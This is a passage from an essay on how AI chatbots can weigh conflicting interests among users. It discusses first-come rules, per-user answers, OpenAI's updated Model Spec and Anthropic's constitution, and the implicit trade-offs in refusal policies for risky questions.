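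Agreed norms can also leave conflicts unresolved. When two equally urgent patients want the same appointment, "urgent cases first" doesn't decide between them. A further rule, such as first come, first served, will favour people who can phone early in the morning. The patients may accept that rule because it is simple and treats everyone alike, but it still benefits some of them more than others, even if nobody has measured by how much.

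### Each user's own aims, within limits

A chatbot can often avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. In the earlier example, 70 people slightly preferred y and 30 strongly preferred z. If each person gets the answer they prefer, the first group gains 70 units and the second gains 120. This is better than giving everyone the same answer, even without a common scale for comparing people's gains, because nobody loses by it.

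OpenAI's published guidance takes roughly this approach. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, released on 29 October 2026, describes how the company's models should behave in terms of five values. Faithfulness to human intent comes first, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls the first value "the foundation" and describes it as helping people pursue what matters to them. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. The company says its models don't yet fully behave this way.

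The Spec cautions against the kind of extrapolation that Yudkowsky proposed. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as their actual decision.

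Anthropic, another AI developer, publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. These are different ways to guide a model's judgement, but a model with good character would still have to choose when two people's interests conflict.

Public opinion could provide some check on a developer's choices. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with those of a model instructed to apply the Spec, and found them broadly aligned. But the company notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. A minority could also object strongly despite broad agreement.

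Serving each user separately works less well when one person's request affects someone else. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, so the Spec has to be about trade-offs, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. *People must remain in control of the future*, a separate OpenAI statement from November 2026, says that AI should "maximize human empowerment". This sounds like a social objective, and maximising total empowerment would require a way to compare one person's power with another's, since a landlord and a tenant can each gain power at the other's expense.

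### Can an AI avoid weighing people against one another?

A defender of explicit objectives can say that every system acting on many people makes trade-offs, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same question about chemicals. An honest answer would benefit 999 of them by 1 unit each, but the last person would use it to harm others. A chatbot that refuses everyone acts as if the harm outweighs the 999 units of benefit, and one that answers acts as if it doesn't. No other policy avoids this comparison unless the chatbot can tell why each person is asking.

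The chatbot may still not have a single social objective. Its developers might also let it answer a second question that carries the same risk of the same harm but benefits people by only 500 units. No single exchange rate between harm and benefit fits both policies, so the chatbot's trade-offs are inconsistent.

Such inconsistency can leave people worse off. If the developers reversed both policies, answering the first question and refusing the second, people would gain 999 units instead of 500, and the expected harm would be the same. This is a strong reason to state the trade-offs and compare them, even for developers who prefer following rules to adding up totals. Someone who shares Rawls's worry about the separateness of persons could still object that the 999 units and the 500 may go to different people.
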